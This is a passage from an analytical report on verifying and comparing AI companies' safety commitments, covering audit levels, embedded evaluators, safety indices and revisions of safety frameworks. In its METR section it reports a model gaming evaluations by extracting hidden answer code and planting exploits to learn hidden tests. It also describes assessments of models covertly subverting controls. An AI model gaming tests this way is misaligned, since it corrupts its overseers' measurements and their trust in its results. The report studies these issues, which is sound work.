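| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

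At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while at AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and also confirms that the model under examination is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with a company that tries to deceive its auditors, and AAL-4 is for cases such as agreements between rival states.

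Publishing the level would do much to distinguish company A from company B, since A's audit would reach AAL-1 at best, while B's would be close to AAL-2. The level does not reflect whether the findings were good, so an indicator should record the findings separately. It should also include the date and the model version, because a company can change a model's tools or filters within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold.

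### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length what each organisation may examine.

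| Assessor | What it may examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed | METR sets priorities within that one run; a second study, of the monitors, awaits agreement on scope |
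| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to monitor and debug them | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; some findings to become public |

These agreements give outsiders more access than most earlier assessments did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas. One is whether models subvert controls during internal use, which is close to the claim that no agent reached an outside system. Apollo will use training records and flagged behaviour as well as its own tests, so it has a better chance of checking such a claim than anyone who sees only the finished model.

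Embedded assessors still can't see as much as an employee can. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

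OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's part was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Thezvi reports that the proposal had included analyzing internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

The four agreements also differ in independence. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and equipment. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its models and improve their alignment, which thezvi likens to contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but Desai's warning about evaluators who helped design the controls under review applies, because Goodfire would partly be evaluating its own work if it later assessed those models.

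thezvi objects that none of the four firms is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for anyone monitoring voluntary promises. Apollo's question about internal use overlaps with the Accord's clause on hacking, but, for example, no assessor will establish whether OpenAI completed every test it had promised before each release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The agreements would probably earn a "yes" on an indicator that covers only whether the company has engaged an outside auditor.

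The pilots fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two lower levels defined by Brundage and colleagues. Apollo's four-month pilot, with its access to training records, resembles AAL-2, but that level also covers the AI company's broader practices, including how it decides on releases. Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to AAL-1, although Transluce will see internal tests and transcripts that outsiders normally don't.

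### Verification and secrecy

As with weight security, the evidence that would settle a claim on other subjects can also help an attacker. Test questions about biological weapons, for example, can contain dangerous information. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and may worry about sharing an assessor with their competitors. Assessors need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that saw them could train its next model to pass.

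Confidential access lets an assessor verify a company's claim without making the evidence public. When a company considers buying a rival, it often sends a "clean team", whose members may read the rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI companies could similarly let assessors work on site, on monitored devices and under a non-disclosure agreement. Software can also help protect secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried a system that protects both the model and the assessor's tests, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. With confidential access, the public has to trust the assessor, so the assessor's competence and independence matter even more than they would if the evidence were public.

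Summary findings can inform the public while giving little help to someone trying to steal the weights. An example is "The auditor found two serious weaknesses in the protection of the weights, and the company has fixed both." The summary also needs to include the audit's scope and level of assurance, or readers will again be unable to tell company A from company B.

The third option is to write a full report and remove the sensitive parts before publication. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI may request redactions in the public version. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But the agreement bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a much bigger restriction than redacting a few details. Apollo Research argues that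 some of the most severe risks may arise in internal use, long before a model's release.

Apollo's own terms, as thezvi quotes them, are better in that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. To publish what employees tell it, Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it or independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

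An indicator should at least record "the assessor asked and the company refused" as a separate answer, so that a refusal can be distinguished from a question nobody asked. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as established auditing standards already provide.

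## What makes results comparable

Two confirmed results may still not be comparable, because the tests behind them may differ. Suppose one company reports that its chatbot refused 98% of dangerous requests in a test, another reports 90%, and auditors confirm both figures. The first company typed in plain questions, such as how to make a nerve agent, while the second paid people to spend days looking for tricks that get past the safeguards. The second chatbot may well be safer, despite its lower score.

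Two results are comparable if a difference between them comes from the companies or their models rather than from the method of measurement.

### Four conditions

1. Both results measure the same thing. "Hours of testing" and "number of tests" both describe effort, but one company can run a thousand automated tests in an hour while another spends a week on a single one.
2. Both have the same scope, meaning the same kinds of models, users and period. A refusal rate for a company's flagship leaves out the cheaper model that most of its customers may use.
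3. Both come from the same procedure. If a trick gets past the safeguards in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries it once will usually report that it fails. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.
4. Both follow the same rule for doubtful cases. A chatbot might refuse to give a recipe but name the textbook that contains it. If 85 of 100 answers are clear refusals and ten are like this one, the refusal rate is 85% or 95%, depending on the rule.

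Few results fully meet all four conditions, so it matters how far a mismatch could move the numbers. If the rule for doubtful cases can change a refusal rate by ten points, a five-point gap between two companies means very little, but a 50-point gap still means a lot. Wang and colleagues' results are fairly comparable because they applied one rubric to all sixteen companies, although Palantir's default points show how much a single rule can shift an average.

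### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

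Safety commitments can depend on measurements like this one. Many safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. METR used its evaluation to judge whether Sol had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

The difficulty was that Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

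| Treatment of a detected cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three cases used the same model, tasks and runs, but the highest result is more than 20 times the lowest.

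Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure is sensible because a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

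The rule also changes Sol's rank. Transformer notes that Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and "at least" 16 for Mythos Preview. At 71 or 270 hours, Sol would be well ahead of both.

Using METR's standard rule for every model would remove this mismatch, but the ranking would still be unreliable. The interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the figures for both Claude models. The rule also covers only the cheating that METR detects, so a model that cheated as often as another but hid it better would get a higher score. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so a small change in procedure could change the result.

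METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached the Critical threshold.

Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would be below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. If the promise didn't specify the rule, the company could choose one after seeing the results. Publishing the result under every reasonable rule, as METR did, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the rule.

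### Google's "new code" and Anthropic's "merged code"

Google and Anthropic both publish the share of their code that AI writes. Neither has promised to keep it below some level, but it interests people who worry about AI systems building their successors with little human oversight. *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026) puts the share at 75% of all new code at Google. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to its main codebase. The gap of more than five points may not mean that Anthropic is ahead, because Google's figure covers new code and Anthropic's covers merged code.

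| Condition | Google, April 2026: 75% | Anthropic, May 2026: over 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Same thing measured | "AI-generated" code that engineers approved; no unit given | Lines of code attributed to Claude |
| Same scope | "All new code at Google" | Lines merged to production |
| Same procedure | Not stated | An attribution system that, according to Anthropic, has gaps |
| Same rule for doubtful cases | Not stated | Code that ordinary software generated counts as not written by Claude |

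Scope alone could account for the gap. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Several different figures can be true of the same company if they differ in scope. In January, Fortune (2026) reported 100% for the engineer Boris Cherny's own code, about 90% for the product Claude Code, and between 70% and 90% for Anthropic as a whole.

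Differences in procedure could matter just as much. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* describes an earlier measure, for AI suggestions that complete code as an engineer types. The measure divides the number of characters engineers accept from the AI by the number they accept or type, and it ignores anything they paste. If an engineer accepts 500 characters, types 500 and pastes 1,000, the AI's share is 50%, but it would be 25% if pasted characters counted. Pichai doesn't explain whether the 75% follows the same method.

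The way a company counts doubtful cases changes its result. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code, of which Claude wrote 700, engineers wrote 200 and ordinary software generated 100. Claude's share is 70% under Anthropic's rule, which keeps the generated lines in the total, and 78% if the company leaves them out. Anthropic therefore calls its figure conservative, and it probably is. But nobody outside Google can tell whether Google's figure is conservative too, so the two companies' figures don't show which one relies more on AI.

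Each company's own trend is more informative. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* gives Google's share as 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% most recently. Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. If each company used the same definition throughout, which neither states outright, both increases are real and very large. Even then, the shares count lines of code, not work done, and Anthropic itself warns that counting lines measures quantity over quality.

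An outsider can sometimes get comparable figures by measuring everyone in the same way. Fortune mentions a study, published in *Science*, of Python functions on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study found that AI had written about 29% of the functions in the United States and a lower share elsewhere. This is better evidence of differences between countries than the two companies' announcements are of differences between companies, though it reveals little about companies' private code.

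### Combining 37 indicators into one grade

Many readers want to know which company is safest overall, but this is even harder to judge than how companies compare on a single indicator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent attempt to answer a similar question. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It wants to make companies' safety practices "visible and comparable" to put reputational pressure on them.

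The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent every company a 35-question survey, mostly about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protections and the independence of outside testers. They then sorted the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts. Because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises and work under different rules, the experts also got a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain.

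The experts graded domains, not individual indicators. Each expert graded every company from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise, using an absolute standard rather than comparing the companies with each other. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

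| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
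| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

Having the same experts assess the same kinds of evidence on the same questions is considerably better than comparing nine companies' own announcements. The current-harms domain includes several benchmarks that test different models on the same questions, which is about as comparable as evidence on AI safety gets. But the benchmarks are narrow, and the institute advises treating them as a minimum.

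The four conditions hold less well elsewhere. The information-sharing domain includes whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which is a policy view rather than a way of sharing information. The models under review aren't always the same either. One grading sheet lists DeepSeek's V4 and another lists its older V3.2, and some of the evidence on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a report on Gemini 3 Pro.

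The experts had no shared rule for missing evidence, the most common doubtful case, so two of them could see the same lack of evidence and give different grades. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of this. It says in its report that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice, as in Wang and colleagues' study. It can't verify individual claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out the security of model weights because companies publish so little about it. It also recognises a tension between letting experts choose their own weightings and keeping the grades consistent.

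Others have objected to the Index itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel that is equally strict with every company lowers all the grades without changing their order, so this is a better reason to suspect that Anthropic's C+ is too low than to doubt that it came first. The choice of domains can still affect the order, since existential safety, for example, makes up a sixth of the total.

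Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies like itself, which release their models' weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators of built-in safeguards, but it doesn't explain the rest of Mistral's grades. For example, Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in the Seoul commitments, which a company can do even if it releases its models' weights.

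### The survey and the ranking

All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that did not. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 126.

Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, in which case the ranking is fine. But the answers may have given the experts evidence they lacked for the companies that didn't answer. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and others such as Meta could close some of the gap by describing theirs in the survey. The grades can't show how much of the split comes from conduct rather than disclosure.

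Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the experts weighted those ten equally, answering added up to 0.07 points to a company's overall score (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). Z.ai answered and scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so answering may well have put Z.ai ahead.

xAI looks like a natural test, since it answered the previous survey, skipped this one and fell from fourth place to seventh. But the experts had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale. The institute had also added two indicators, on major incidents and on military use, and a new member had joined the panel. It isn't possible to tell how much of the fall was due to xAI's silence.

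A company that answers can also draw criticism it would have avoided by staying silent. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside tests took place relative to its own internal use of a model, and it admitted that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use.

The institute could find out how much the survey affects the grades by asking the experts to grade every company twice, first on public evidence alone and then with the survey answers. This would take little extra preparation because the grading sheets already highlight those answers. If the companies ranked in the same order both times, readers could stop worrying that the survey affects the ranking.

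### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose company A scores 3.0 for its safety documents and 1.0 for its practice, while company B scores 1.5 and 2.2. Which one comes out ahead depends on the weights:

| Weight on documents / practice | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 2.20 | 1.78 | A |
| 50% / 50% | 2.00 | 1.85 | A |
| 30% / 70% | 1.60 | 1.99 | B |

If *w* is the weight on documents, A's lead is 2.7*w* − 1.2, so A is ahead whenever documents count for more than about 44%. The right weight depends on what the reader wants to know, so further evidence about A or B can't establish it. Readers who want to hold companies to their word have good reason to care about documents, because it is hard to hold a company to something it hasn't written down. Practice should matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model will cause harm next month, though outsiders usually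 know less about it and the score will be less certain.

Averaging also lets good documents make up for bad practice, which is questionable when the bad practice could cause a disaster. One alternative is to use each company's lower score, which gives A 1.0 and B 1.5.

Weighting domains equally is also a choice, and it can give individual indicators unequal weights. The AI Safety Index counts each domain as a sixth of the total, but governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If the experts weighted indicators equally within each domain, a governance indicator would count for about 4.2% of the overall score and an information-sharing indicator for about 1.7%. The institute probably didn't intend this 2.5-fold difference.

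Weights can't change the order of two companies if one does better in every domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than each of the other six companies in all six domains, so they would stay ahead under any weighting. The weights do matter among the lower-ranked companies. xAI has higher grades than Alibaba Cloud for risk assessment and safety frameworks, but lower ones for current harms and governance. If current harms is left out, a rough calculation from the letter grades puts xAI slightly ahead, by 0.54 to 0.48.

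### What the ranking can support

The Index is decent evidence that the top three companies have better safety practices than the other six, as far as outsiders can see. If one accepts the panel's standards, it also supports the finding that all nine are weak on existential safety, where the best grade is a D+.

The overall score can't support fine distinctions between companies. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. But if four experts graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from a C to a B, the company's overall score would rise by 0.04, four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Closing the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would take about 17 such changes. Z.ai's lead is especially fragile because it depends on decimals that aren't shown in the letter grades. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter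 or a better one in every domain.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the table because a C+ starts at 2.3, although it appears as a C+ in the report's text. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-.

The Index also doesn't measure how dangerous a company is. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic is four times as safe. A company with careful procedures and extremely capable models could pose a greater risk than a careless company whose models can't do much harm.

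An overall grade doesn't show whether a company kept its promises, because the experts applied their own standards rather than the commitments each company had signed. The grading sheets are more useful for this. They record, for example, that Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments and that neither has published a safety framework. That fact is easy to check and means the same thing for both companies, even though one got a D- overall and the other an F.

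## Indicators that companies choose for themselves

All signatories of the Seoul commitments promised a safety framework, but each company chooses the risks, capability thresholds and tests in its own framework. The text that AGORA archived places a few limits on this choice. Companies should set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", such as their home governments, and explain how they decided on them. They should also give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A company may change its approach later, but it has to announce the change and give its reasons.

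### Who has published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what each signatory has published. In December 2025 it covered twenty companies, four of which (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA) joined after the original sixteen.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
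| Published something else (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance); Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline for publishing frameworks was the Paris summit of February 2025. An earlier copy of METR's list has eleven frameworks, with NVIDIA's missing and xAI's still a draft. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve, including NVIDIA's, and in autumn 2026 METR still described its analysis on its website as covering twelve. As far as these records show, companies that hadn't published within a few weeks of the deadline haven't published since.

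Sixty percent of signatories kept the promise, or 70% if IBM's and Samsung's documents count. Those documents probably shouldn't count, because the signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

Sources can disagree even on whether a company has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) recorded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having published one. A month later, METR listed Zhipu among the six companies that had not, and the institute's grading sheets of July 2026 agree with METR. The November entry may have relied on the company's own account, as the entries for Anthropic and xAI explicitly did on whether they had carried out their frameworks.

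Whether a company has published a framework is a generous indicator, because the framework may not contain what the company promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Six companies have the thresholds and both sets of halting conditions: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A framework without capability thresholds isn't necessarily a breach, since the Seoul text also accepts other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk.

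### Three thresholds for cyber attacks

Most of the frameworks cover cyber attacks, so this risk is a good test of whether self-chosen thresholds can be compared. The table shows three cyber attack thresholds as they stood in December 2025, taken from the policy texts that METR collected.

| | OpenAI, "High" | Amazon, "Critical" | Meta, second cyber outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Help someone to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation | Find and exploit vulnerabilities in popular, well-protected software |
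| Who is using it | Not specified | Someone with roughly undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Not specified |
| Compared with what | "Existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks | Public research and tools, such as internet search | Flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find; black-market prices |
| What the company then does | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | "Appropriate safeguards" | At the critical level, stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

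All three companies worry about models that automate the discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities, so the same test could provide evidence for all three thresholds. However, levels with the same name don't necessarily match. Amazon's "Critical" level is much closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical", which is for models that can find and exploit such vulnerabilities in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

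The companies' thresholds differ in how much expertise the user has and how hard the task is. Suppose a model can find and exploit serious flaws in a popular web browser, but only after an experienced hacker has set it up. Each flaw would have taken a team of experts two weeks to find. OpenAI would probably have to treat the model as High. Amazon could say the model doesn't meet its threshold because someone with undergraduate-level knowledge couldn't have used it this way, and Meta could say the same because two weeks is less than a month. Meta also defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so whether a model meets them can depend on what other companies have already released.

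An outsider could work around much of this by running one test and recording what the model found, how much help it needed, how long experts would have taken and what the attempt cost. Anyone could then apply each company's threshold to the same results. This wouldn't work for Google DeepMind, whose threshold is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" and doesn't specify a user, task or quantity. Nor would it work for Anthropic, which at the time listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation and had set no threshold.

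Numbers would make the thresholds easier to check, but not necessarily stricter. xAI has two numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test, and they should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure. Anyone with access to the model could check the second limit, but it is weak, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet it.

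At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### Scoring twelve frameworks on one scale

A reader can still compare the documents by applying one rubric to all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does this for the twelve published frameworks. The team, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (reducing the risks) and governance (who decides and who checks).

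Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for decent treatment with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The team published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

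| Company | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
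| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. The other industries have also had decades to develop their practices. The last row is therefore more useful than the distance from 100%. It shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. Everything it would need to do is already written down by at least one of them.

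Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. No company describes a process for finding kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet. None expresses the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity, although OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Eight of the twelve score 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, which makes it hard to meet the Seoul condition that someone should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

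In Stelling and colleagues' study, as in Wang and colleagues', a company with strong safeguards can score badly because it wrote little about them. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for promising an audit even if the auditor is incompetent. The scores also don't measure whether a company follows its framework. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card).

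xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had put most of its framework into practice. That could be true, because it is easier to carry out most of a framework that requires little, and xAI's scored 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve frameworks rated. A company could do better on an indicator such as "share of the framework implemented" by promising less, so that indicator should always appear next to a measure of what the framework contains.

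Small differences in the scores deserve little weight. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the overall score, so three such changes could erase Meta's lead over Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, an assessment that covers more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. A sceptical reader should check G42's score first, although SaferAI's involvement doesn't show that the score is wrong.

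### Changing the measure after the promise

Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is no longer in force. Under that version, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

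*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. It used to commit to security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights, but now recommends it instead. Cyber operations, which had been under investigation, are no longer in the policy. The safeguards already in place remain.

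Anthropic also reworded its thresholds in February and again over the following months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, is the fifth version in less than five months.

| Threshold | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | The model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
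| New chemical or biological weapons | Substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Significant help to, for example, expert-backed teams, with potential harm far beyond COVID-19 | The model can stand in for scarce specialists, with potential harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The first threshold clearly went up in February. Besides the threshold in the table, version 2.2 had a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and kept roughly the higher one. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher therefore no longer obliges Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

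It's much harder to tell which way the weapons threshold moved between February and July. The threshold now requires harm on the level of COVID-19 rather than far beyond it, so it covers more weapons. But the model now has to do the job of a world-leading specialist, which may be harder than giving "significant" help. An indicator such as "Anthropic has never passed a threshold without the required safeguards" could stay true through all these versions but mean something different in each.

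Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the February revision. First, the thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have come out. Second, governments have acted slowly and now put more emphasis on competitiveness. Third, Anthropic may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. It cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

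The ambiguity of the thresholds matters most for measurement. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds and has full access to its models, yet it couldn't always tell whether a model had crossed one. An outsider would have been even less able to tell. Anthropic deserves some credit for applying the stronger safeguards in the doubtful cases and for admitting the problem publicly.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but became more positive about it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that people who took the old promise as binding will trust the new ones less, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without similar ones. They think being honest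 about this is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more critical. It recommends that Anthropic reverse part of version 3.0 and describes the industry's frameworks in general as having "weak teeth".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. That is true, but the main weakness of self-chosen measures is that a company can rewrite the ones it might fail.

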